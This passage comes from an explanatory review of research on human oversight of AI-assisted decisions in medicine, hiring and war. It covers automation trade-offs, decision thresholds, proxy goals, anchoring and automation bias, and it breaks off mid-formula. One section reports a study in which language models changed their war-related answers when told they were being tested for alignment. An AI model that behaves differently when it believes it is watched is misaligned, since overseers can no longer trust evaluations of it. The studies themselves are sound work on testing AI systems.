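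Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then reported their own study in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Eight licensed crews each worked at four degrees of automation in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The software guided them through the plant's operating procedures. During a routine test, a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the software could not continue to its next instruction. The crew had to realise that they could close off the line with a second valve. They faced the same problem again later, when other equipment failed and when the reactor shut itself down.

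With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. They dealt with the valve no worse, and their workload did not fall.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied with five objections:

- The valve failed, while the software that was supposed to help kept working. Software that helps people to manage faults might well improve their handling of a fault elsewhere in the plant.
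- The measure of situation awareness was unsuitable. After each run, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this too little weight.
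- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The experiment had no measure of normal performance, so it could not test a trade-off between normal performance and failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To answer the point about numbers, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and again found no significant effect of automation on response time or task performance. The larger dataset weakens the fourth objection considerably. They also replied, correctly, that the meta-analysis had itself accepted a loose mixture of measures of situation awareness.

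The objection about the valve is harder to settle, because it depends on what counts as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argued from aviation accidents and incidents that experimenters had defined failure too narrowly. On a Turkish Airlines flight in 2009, for example, a faulty altimeter gave the automatic throttle a false reading, and the throttle cut engine power during the approach to Amsterdam. It responded to that reading as its designers intended. The journal published fifteen commentaries on the article, and by their account none defended the sudden, unexplained breakdown as typical of real failures.

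The stuck valve seems a fair test of one common situation, in which software can't handle a problem and a person has to take over. But the crew could see that the procedure had stopped, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted if the software had carried on and wrongly reported that every valve was closed.

Accident records don't settle the matter either. Wickens and colleagues point out that aviation reports often name lost awareness as a possible cause, and it played a part in 58% of the 26 automation-related accidents and incidents that Gawron compiled in 2019. So experienced crews do lose track of automated systems. But a list of accidents leaves out the flights that automation kept safe, and we can't tell from it whether the same crews would have done better with fewer stages automated.

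Wickens and colleagues call the application to real workplaces an open issue. The trade-off has fairly good support for novices on laboratory tasks, but the best direct test of a handover with professionals found no effect, and very little else has been tested with them. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that the classic results came from trained operators with well-defined tasks, whereas people with no training now use generative AI for almost anything. It is not known whether the lumberjack effect is stronger, weaker or different for them.

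### When does automating another stage pay?

Even if the effect is real, it doesn't follow that the late stages should stay manual. The gain in normal use may be worth the occasional loss. Let *G* be the average gain from automating one more stage when the system works, *L* the average loss when it fails, and *p* the proportion of cases in which it fails. Automating the stage pays if

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*, which is the same as *p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

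Suppose a hospital already uses software to flag suspected sepsis and is considering whether to let it choose the antibiotic as well. Compared with leaving the choice to a doctor, the patient gets an effective drug five minutes sooner when the software chooses correctly and 45 minutes later when it chooses wrongly. With *G* = 5 and *L* = 45, the limit is 5/50, or 10%. At a failure rate of 4%, the hospital saves an average of three minutes per patient, and at 20% it loses an average of five.

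Whether automation is worthwhile can differ between stages of the same system. If the flag alone saves three minutes when it is right and loses nine when it is wrong, it is worth having at any failure rate below 25%. If the flag and the automated choice of drug each fail in 15% of cases, the hospital should keep the flag and leave the drug to the doctor. In practice, the lumberjack effect means that automating later stages may bring a larger gain, but if the loss grows faster than the gain, those stages need a more reliable machine.

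*L* also depends on the people around the system. If doctors catch half of the wrong choices before they do any harm, the average loss falls to 22.5 minutes and the limit rises to about 18%. If doctors get out of practice and take longer to correct a failure, raising the loss to 95 minutes, the limit drops to 5%. A hospital that measures *L* in the first month, when its doctors are still used to choosing antibiotics themselves, may therefore set the limit too high.

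When failures are very harmful, it is also hard to show that the system is good enough. If *G* stays at 5 and *L* is 4,995, the limit is 0.1%. To be 95% confident of meeting it, the hospital would need about 3,000 test cases in a row without a failure, and the cases would have to resemble the patients it treats.

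## Must people choose the goals and decide which errors are acceptable?

The calculation of when to let software choose an antibiotic measured every mistake in minutes of delay. A machine can estimate how often it will be wrong and how long each mistake will take to correct, but a person had to decide to count delay rather than side effects or the spread of resistant bacteria. The best-known argument for keeping people in charge of goals is based on this difference between estimating what will happen and deciding how much it matters. The difference is real, and ignoring it has harmed patients. But this doesn't mean a person must weigh the outcomes again in every case, and the people who weigh them are often not the ones accountable for the decision.

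### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) distinguish between prediction and judgment in decision-making. Prediction uses known information to fill in something unknown, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment means working out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. A bank would have little to weigh if it knew which payments were fraudulent, but if it puts the chance of fraud at 20%, it also needs to know how much it would lose by paying a thief and how much by turning away an honest customer.

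In their notation, the decision-maker chooses the action *x* that maximizes the expected value of *u*(*x*, *θ*), where *θ* is the unknown state of the world and *u* is the payoff. Better AI improves the estimated probabilities of the different values of *θ*, but it doesn't supply *u*. One of their examples is a scan report that gives a mass in the liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. The report doesn't settle whether a biopsy is worth its risks in each case. Nor does it settle whether the radiologist should decide that, or someone later in the process who knows the patient.

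As prediction gets cheaper, organisations will make more predictions, and somebody has to decide what to do about each one. The economists concluded that cheaper prediction generally makes judgment more valuable, just as cheaper bread makes butter more valuable, provided the judgment isn't too difficult. They had already qualified this in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), concluding that better prediction raises the value of some kinds of judgment and lowers that of others.

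Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay applied the argument to war in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) and *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). In war, judgment means setting objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement. They thought AI could do little to help with this. Their 2020 essay sorted military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgment.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
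|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

The rocket launcher on the farm road is a case of clear goals and sparse data. The army knows what it wants to destroy but can see it only partly through the trees, so even a machine that follows the goal exactly may hit the wrong truck.

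This theory assumes, rather than shows, that only people can judge. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledged this and defended the assumption by arguing that AI had no way, beyond rudimentary experiments, to infer what a person values. Developers have since trained language models on people's preferences, and those models will readily weigh one harm against another. Researchers can now test whether the models weigh harms as a doctor or a commander would.

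### How values turn into a number

Values often enter an AI-assisted decision as a threshold, the probability above which somebody acts. Let *p* be the probability that acting is correct, C1 the cost of acting wrongly and C2 the cost of wrongly holding back. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and holding back has an expected cost of *p* × C2. It is right to act if

(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2, which is the same as *p* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

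The threshold is 0.5 if the two errors are equally bad, and 0.9 if acting wrongly is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back.

Suppose image-recognition software gives an 85% probability that the truck under the trees is a launcher. Two commanders can agree completely about the evidence and still have reason to act differently. One who considers killing a farmer in an ordinary truck as bad as letting a launcher shell the town again should attack, while one who considers killing the farmer nine times worse should keep watching.

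Suppose that software gives an 85% probability that a small lump in a patient's kidney is cancer. If removing part of a healthy kidney is as bad as leaving a cancer in place, the surgeon should operate. But small kidney tumours often grow slowly, and the surgeon can scan again in a few months, so operating wrongly may be worse than waiting wrongly. If it is nine times as bad, the surgeon should operate only when the probability is above 90%. The threshold for treating suspected sepsis is usually lower. If missing a case is nine times as bad as giving an unnecessary antibiotic, a doctor should treat at any probability above 10%.

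The formula works only if the probabilities are accurate. When software reports 90% but is right 70% of the time, three in ten of those actions will be mistakes instead of one in ten.

Conversely, a threshold of *t* implies that C1 is *t* / (1 − *t*) times C2, so setting software to label a truck "launcher" at 0.8 means counting a wrongful attack as four times as bad as a missed launcher, even if nobody intended that. If a hospital raises its sepsis threshold from 0.1 to 0.3 because nurses can't answer all the alarms, a missed case goes from counting as nine times as bad as a false alarm to only 2.3 times as bad. The change may be sensible, since alarms don't help patients if everyone ignores them, but it also affects which patients the hospital will miss, and it can be mistaken for a purely technical setting. In war, the same trade-off can take the form of a limit on expected civilian deaths,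 as in the casualty allowances that officers reportedly used with the Israeli targeting system Lavender.

### When something easier to measure replaces the goal

Designers can train software to predict only what has been recorded, so they often replace the real goal with a stand-in, or proxy. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined commercial software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost.

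The researchers obtained the scores, diagnoses, test results and bills of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital, and compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This was because Black patients generated about $1,800 a year less in costs than white patients with the same number of conditions, partly because they had poorer access to care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health at each score, the Black share of the patients put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

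The software was built to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups, so anyone who checked its predictions against later bills would have found no problem. Doctors could also recommend patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

Changing what the model predicted had a much larger effect. When the researchers trained their own models on the same kind of data, Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 27% if it predicted active chronic conditions. Working with the manufacturer on records of 3.7 million patients, they found that predicting a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%.

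In hiring, the goal is usually to find able people, but an employer can't observe the ability of people it has never employed. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on CVs it had received over ten years, mostly from men, according to Reuters' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018). The tool favoured candidates who resembled those the company had preferred before. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers neutralised those terms but couldn't be sure the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned the project.

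Other employers have used tenure, meaning how long a person stays in the job. Cathy O'Neil (2016), in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, describes how Xerox found that call-centre applicants with long commutes were more likely to quit. Many of them lived in poor neighbourhoods, so the company left commuting out of its model and accepted slightly worse predictions. Tenure is a reasonable goal, because replacing staff is expensive. But the reason to leave commutes out came from a value that the model did not contain, so a more accurate model would only have strengthened the case for using them.

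### Who sets the goal in practice?

In Obermeyer's study, the software's manufacturer had already decided that cost should stand for need, so nobody at the hospital had to choose that goal. This is compatible with the economists' theory. Agrawal and colleagues describe automation as the encoding of judgment in a machine. Goldfarb and Lindsay give a medical example: if a diagnosis points to one clear treatment, the developer can specify the response in advance and leave the doctor little to do. Their 2022 article, in a passage reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, calls its model of decisions "agnostic about implementation", meaning that people, organisations or technology could carry out any part of it. Goldfarb and Lindsay doubt that this is practical in war, because they expect too many unforeseen situations for anyone to specify the right response to each.

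A person doesn't have to weigh the outcomes every time. One judgment can cover thousands of routine cases, and it will be applied consistently. But if that judgment is wrong, the same mistake will be repeated across those cases, and the person who made the judgment may work for a supplier and never meet the people it affects.

Buying a general-purpose model can have the same effect without anyone writing down a goal. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models, now outdated, direct the countries in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Drinkall concluded that an army that selects a model also selects a level of legal and moral risk. On that view, a procurement office can settle part of a question that military doctrine assigns to the commander.

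Leaving the question to the commander or the patient doesn't fully solve the problem, because people state their goals inconsistently. Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe an experiment by Barbara McNeil and colleagues on lung cancer treatment. Surgery gave patients a better chance than radiation of surviving five years, but some would die during or soon after the operation. When the researchers gave the figures as the number of people who would live, 18% of participants preferred radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as the number who would die. The wording affected experienced doctors at least as much as patients. A hospital that asked its doctors for C1 and C2 could therefore get different thresholds depending on how it worded the question.

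*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that positive or negative details irrelevant to a dilemma shifted language models' moral choices in some cases, much as they shift people's.

AI may still be useful for finding out what people want. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu gave four models 30 business problems and had them point out what was unclear. Experts in the area then supplied the missing information. The models' advice improved for strategic, tactical and operational decisions, and most of all in how well it kept to the stated constraints. In a hospital, a model might point out that "catch sepsis early without overloading the wards" leaves out how many false alarms are too many. The hospital would still have to set that limit. It would also need to choose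 the model carefully, since some of the four followed flawed instructions from managers instead of challenging them.

### Do language models weigh harms as doctors and commanders do?

If a model's values matched those of the responsible person, it would matter less which of them weighed the options. In medicine, the values match only partly. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models and 25 American physicians 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. One case asked whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model and physician gave to patient autonomy, patient benefit, avoiding harm, and justice.

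Eight of the models fell within the range of the individual physicians. The other four gave autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, while the physicians as a group gave it 44%. The exact weights are uncertain because they depend on which principles each option is judged to serve. When other physicians relabelled the options, the top-ranked principle changed for half of the models, but the models' ranking by distance from the physicians stayed much the same.

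The physicians also disagreed with each other far more than any model disagreed with itself. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option, while 11 of the 12 models gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the cases. Chandak and colleagues compare a typical model to an opinionated physician. A patient who disagrees with such a physician can look for another one, but a hospital that relies on a single model gives every patient the same opinion. Agreement with physicians may not be the right standard, since the patient has to live with the result.

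There is less evidence about war, and models seem to match people less well there. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a comparison with commanders. It compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a US–China crisis. The models of the time could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses changed with the scenario.

In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with American students in four crisis simulations. Each model chose the same action as the students in 25% to 54% of first-round decisions, but in only 16% to 33% of second-round decisions. Some of that drop may be because the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement, had only one round and so isn't included in the second-round figures. The researchers also did not measure how often two groups of students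 would have agreed with each other.

Other studies have found large differences between models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), eight models advised nuclear-armed states in 76 crises. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons. When the researchers asked the same question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed in just 43% of cases. Unanimity was harder to reach than in the medical study, because there were five options rather than two, but a commander who asked twice could easily have received different advice. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), which tested 21 models on American law-of-war and military ethics rules, also found substantial variation between them.

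Even a model whose answers look acceptable in a test may weigh factors differently in use. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the odds of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. For 17 of the models, the odds of success mattered most. Chupilkin then added one sentence to the start of the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness fell from 21 to 7, and civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 models, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

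An army or a hospital that wants to know a model's values therefore has to test it without announcing the test, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model. If the possible errors are known in advance, the army or hospital can avoid much of this testing by setting C1 and C2 itself and using the model only to estimate *p*, as the commander watching the truck could. This is harder when the model also proposes what to do, because its values can then affect which options the commander sees.

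## What is lost when AI generates the options?

A commander can set the goal, decide which errors are acceptable and still choose badly because the best option never came up. The list of options limits every later stage, since people can reject a bad option but can't add a missing one unless they notice it is missing.

Suppose 500 people apply for a job and 50 of them would do it well. Software shortlists 100 applicants, including 40 of the good ones. A recruiter reads the shortlist and recognises 90% of those 40, so 36 of the 50 good applicants, or 72%, get through both stages. A recruiter who recognised every good applicant on the shortlist could raise that only to 80%, while a shortlist that included all 50 would raise it to 90% with the same recruiter.

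A longer shortlist helps up to a point. With 200 names it might include 95% of the good applicants, but the recruiter has twice as much to read. If that lowers the recognition rate to 75%, the recruiter will identify about 71% of all the good applicants, slightly fewer than before.

The damage from omitting a good option also depends on how many good options exist. An illness usually has one correct diagnosis, and a list that omits it will lead to the right treatment only by luck. An army that wants to destroy a bridge may have five workable plans and need only one. If each plan had an independent 80% chance of making the list, all five would be missing only about three times in 10,000, though the best would still be missing one time in five. An employer may be happy with any of several good applicants, but each applicant it never considers loses a chance at the job.

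### Screening and ranking job applicants

Some hiring software rejects applicants, and some only ranks them. Ranking keeps every applicant on the list, but if a recruiter only has time to read the top 100 CVs, the applicant ranked 101st is no better off than one the software rejected. Ranking does help when the top applicants are disappointing, since the recruiter can then read further down.

Fairness at a later stage doesn't correct a biased shortlist. If Amazon had used the recruiting tool it abandoned to choose its shortlists, even an unbiased interview panel would have met fewer graduates of the two women's colleges.

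The loss grows when many employers use the same software. Suppose a good applicant applies to three employers, each of which wrongly screens out 20% of good applicants. All three will reject this person 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they share one tool and one set of criteria.

An employer can estimate how many good applicants its software misses by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs. In the example above, the software rejected 400 people, ten of them good. A sample of 100 would contain two or three of the ten on average, but roughly one sample in eighteen would contain none, so the employer would need to repeat the check. A bias audit doesn't replace this check, because it compares groups with each other and can pass a tool that rejects good applicants from every group at the same rate.

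### Who should go first?

Suppose software lists the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases. A doctor who only chooses from that list can be right in at most 80% of cases, but a doctor who adds to it may do better. Suppose the doctor would think of the correct diagnosis in 60% of cases when working alone. If the doctor and the software miss it in unrelated cases, their combined list omits it only 8% of the time (0.4 × 0.2). If the doctor thinks of it only when the software does too, the combined list is no better than the software's. The doctor therefore improves the list only by thinking of diagnoses the software misses, which is less likely after seeing the software's list. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters.

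In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested both orders with 70 American physicians. The AI was a customised version of GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. For each, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps.

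In one group, the AI gave its own analysis before the physicians answered. In the other, the physicians answered first using conventional resources such as Google and medical databases, pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and then kept or revised them. Their original answers, made without AI, served as the baseline.

Physicians scored 75% on average with conventional resources, 82% when the AI's output came second and 85% when it came first. The AI alone averaged 87%, with a median of about 90%. Chance could explain the three-point gap between the two orders, and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference that small. But physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, with a plausible range of about 1 to 16 points.

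One likely reason is that the AI was better at these cases than the physicians, so the group that relied on it more did better. Another is that the AI was less useful when it went second, because the physician's diagnoses anchored it too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses on the same case 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. The AI normally listed five diagnoses, so a list that included all three of the physician's had room for at most two that the physician had missed.

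The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is large. It arose even though the AI had instructions to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse each case before giving it the physician's answers.

In an earlier trial, the AI worked from the images alone, so only the people could be anchored. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside each X-ray, while eight had to record their own view before seeing the AI's.

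Radiologists who committed to a judgment before seeing the AI's agreed with it on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for those who saw the AI's immediately. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who committed first marked it as present 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

The clearest sign of anchoring came from findings near 60% confidence, the threshold at which the software displayed a red flag. Crossing the threshold raised the chance that a radiologist would mark the finding by an estimated 24 percentage points among those who saw the AI's output immediately, and by 11 points among those who had committed to an answer first. The effect was much weaker for findings that needed urgent care, perhaps because the radiologists examined those more carefully.

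Committing first made people more independent of good advice as well as bad. On the findings where experts usually agree, the results were:

| | Saw the AI immediately | Committed first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Taken at face value, seeing the AI's answer immediately gains two points when the AI is right and loses four when it is wrong. By the same reasoning as for automating the choice of antibiotic, this is a net gain if the AI is wrong less than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. The differences are small enough that chance may account for some of them, but they fit the result from Everett's trial that seeing the AI's answer first tends to help when the AI is much more reliable than the person.

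The radiologists who saw the AI output immediately also agreed more with each other, a drawback that calculation leaves out. A hospital asks two doctors for separate opinions so that one might notice what the other misses. The second opinion is less useful if both doctors started from the same AI output.

Fogliato's trial measured anchoring rather than omission, because the form listed all 33 findings and everyone had to consider each one. It also exposed a weakness of asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The eight radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI, which was about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with it. Everett's physicians were more willing to revise. After they read the AI's second opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

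### Drafting plans for a commander

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a US Army research tool that drafts several possible plans, which military staffs call courses of action. The commander supplies the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side, and a language model returns plans, each with a name, a purpose and a map. The commander then picks one and asks for changes in ordinary language.

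The researchers tested it in a version of the video game StarCraft II adapted to represent an attack across a river. After two rounds of human feedback, the best version scored 3.4% below a human expert on average. It also lost more units than the expert, probably because it gave all its orders at the start, while the expert could redirect units throughout the game.

The feedback improved the plans. In one example, the tool's first draft did not send the attacking aircraft against the enemy's aircraft, and a person had to ask for that. But the researchers used the same two prepared comments every time, so the test did not measure whether a commander under pressure would have noticed what was missing. According to Soldier Systems' *Army Data Researchers Reshape Soldier-AI Collaboration to Strengthen, Accelerate Battlefield Planning* (2026), the tool was still experimental in July 2026, and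 the Army planned to study how such software changes planning staff's responsibilities.

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with human planners in a series of trials called DASH. In the second trial, AI produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff produced three in about 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported that some of the AI's plans would not have worked and that the errors were subtle, such as a sensor unsuited to the weather.

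The third trial went much better. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of one tool's plans were viable, compared with 48% of those from human planners, who took about 19 minutes. That tool was the best of several competing ones, and the simulation couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused trouble in the previous trial. Even so, the result is strong evidence that software can draft workable plans faster and more reliably than people under time pressure.

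These percentages measure how many of the proposed plans would work, but the shortlist calculation requires the share of all workable plans that the tool proposed. A tool could achieve 100% viability by proposing ten workable versions of the same frontal attack.

Producing more plans doesn't solve this, because somebody has to choose among them. In the second trial, two developers' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. A commander won't read 300 plans, so software will probably have to shortlist its own output.

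The best evidence on omissions comes from mission analysis, the part of planning in which staff read all the available documents and define the problem before anyone proposes a solution. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026) tested 20 language models on the paperwork for ten fictional crises. Experts had written 1,257 requirements for a sound analysis, including mistakes to avoid, and the best model met 62% of them.

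When a model failed to include something the experts wanted, about 60% of the failures were outright omissions and less than 2% were wrong or unsupported content. The researchers could not classify another 28%. In one case, the documents named seven partner governments, and the model's brief mentioned only "willing regional partners". A reviewer would find no error in that phrase, but a planner relying on it would not know whose airfields to ask for.

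The models did worst at identifying the information a commander would need before deciding, where they met 31% of the requirements. Besides leaving things out, they made three to five of the listed mistakes in each brief. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no briefs by human staff for comparison, because a planning team takes a week or more to write one. We therefore can't tell whether people would have left out less.

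Army planners already work from drafts like these. An account published by the Modern War Institute describes staff using an AI tool to extract the main points from their documents during mission analysis. People still had to validate the essential tasks and judge the assumptions and risks, but "what changed was the starting point". An Air Force officer in the third DASH trial also praised the AI for providing "a solid starting point". Both saw this as a benefit, and it probably is for a tired staff with a deadline. However, the radiologists were also most strongly anchored when they started from the AI's output.

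### Who proposes and who selects?

A person who selects the final option may have had little part in producing it. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), Guo, Gui and colleagues measured proposing and selecting options separately while building an AI model of the same name. They collected 769 task records from 56 people on the project and asked who had proposed and who had selected the goals, the methods and the acceptance criteria.

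For methods, the most common arrangement was for AI to propose and a person to select, which accounted for 55.4% of decisions. AI both proposed and made the final choice in another 9.2%, so it proposed 64.6% of methods in total. Goals were much less likely to come from AI, which proposed them for a person to select in only 16.9% of cases. People made the final choice for 85.5% of methods, 93.4% of goals, and 81.9% of acceptance criteria.

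In this survey, AI developers described their own work, often on tasks they could redo if something went wrong. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often doctors or officers would accept AI proposals, but they do show that people can make nearly all the final choices of method while AI supplies most of the options.

In the records, about 96% of the AI's main outputs ended up in the finished work in some form, although more than half needed substantial revision. For a third of the completed tasks where people had used AI, they said they could not have done their part without it. In those cases, they may have chosen well among the AI's suggestions, but they were less likely to notice a method it had failed to suggest.

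### Can AI widen the choice?

People also miss options, often more than the software does. The planners in the third DASH trial produced mostly unworkable plans, and the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study scored lowest without AI. The AI improved their worst answers most, and the researchers had designed it to offer more diagnoses than the physicians were required to give. A doctor who has seen ten cases of flu in a morning may not think of a rare infection that software would list. An Air Force colonel argued in Henley's report that a bomber may have several approaches to a target, each with its own risks and need for support, and that machines can explore many of them at once.

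This is a good argument for including AI at this stage, because banning it would often make the list worse. In the earlier example, the software listed the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, while the doctor thought of it in 60%. The argument is weaker support for letting AI produce the whole list, since many options may still cover only a narrow range.

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas for new products became less diverse when AI generated them. The researchers tested several remedies, including mixing ideas from different models, telling a model to make its ideas bolder, and having people identify the problems while AI proposed the solutions. Variety is more valuable in product design than in diagnosis, where a long list of unlikely diseases can lead to needless tests. But if every diagnosis on the list follows the same line of thought, the list could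 leave out the correct one.

Guo and colleagues describe a similar limit in their project, where most of the AI's proposals were variations on a direction that a researcher had already chosen. They warn that AI agents can share blind spots, so more agents may make more attempts without exploring much further. Asking the same model for another ten options is therefore likely to add less than asking someone who hasn't seen the first ten.

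When time allows, it makes sense for the person and the software to list options separately and then combine the lists, which may not take much longer. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's answer spent about a minute more on each case, though that difference could be due to chance. Fogliato's radiologists took about the same time in either order. A doctor could write down three possible diagnoses before opening the AI's list, and a targeting team could note two ways to attack a launcher while the drone is still tracking it. A recruiter can't list applicants they have never heard of, so they would have to read some of the CVs the software rejected instead.

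## Do people catch the AI's mistakes when they check its advice?

Researchers test how well people check an AI's recommendations by mixing wrong answers into the advice and recording who accepts them. People accept many of the wrong answers, even when they have several minutes per case and, in some studies, training. They also reject some of the right ones, which can do as much damage.

### Errors planted in medical advice

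In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to work through six written cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could read or ignore ChatGPT's recommendation for each case, and could also use ordinary medical references. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for half of the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

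In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a plausible range of 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

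These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the two groups scored the same on those cases, the physicians given wrong advice scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to the research summary service NEJM Clinician, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

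The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from physicians who would have got the case wrong anyway and missed out on correct help. A 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues has the same limitation. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

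Two newer studies also measured how well people did without AI, and their results are less alarming. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight French pathologists examine 115 slides of tissue from the larynx twice, once with AI and once without, at least two weeks apart. The pathologists recognised 82.7% of invasive cancers without the AI and 88.8% with it. Across 312 readings of cancer slides, they missed 54 cancers without the AI and about 35 with it.

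In 19 of those 35 misses, the AI had missed the cancer too. These 19 involved six slides, and pathologists working without the AI had recognised the cancer on four of them. In another 15 readings, the AI correctly reported cancer, usually with high confidence, and the pathologist downgraded it to a precancerous lesion. Pathologists therefore missed nearly as many cancers by rejecting good advice as by agreeing with bad advice.

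*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports a radiography study in which people recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their minds. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students gained 13.0 points from correct feedback but lost 9.6 from incorrect feedback. By the same break-even calculation as for the automated choice of antibiotic, the feedback improves accuracy unless the AI is wrong in more than 74% of cases, or 58% for students. The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which a hospital may not want to do.

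### Why more distrust can make things worse

A warning that makes people more suspicious of AI will usually help them catch errors, but they may also reject more of its correct advice. Whether the warning improves accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. Let *q* be the proportion of cases in which it is right, *a* the share of its right advice that people follow, *b* the share of its wrong advice that they follow, and *r* how often they find the correct answer after rejecting wrong advice. If rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong answer, then

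accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *b*) × *r*

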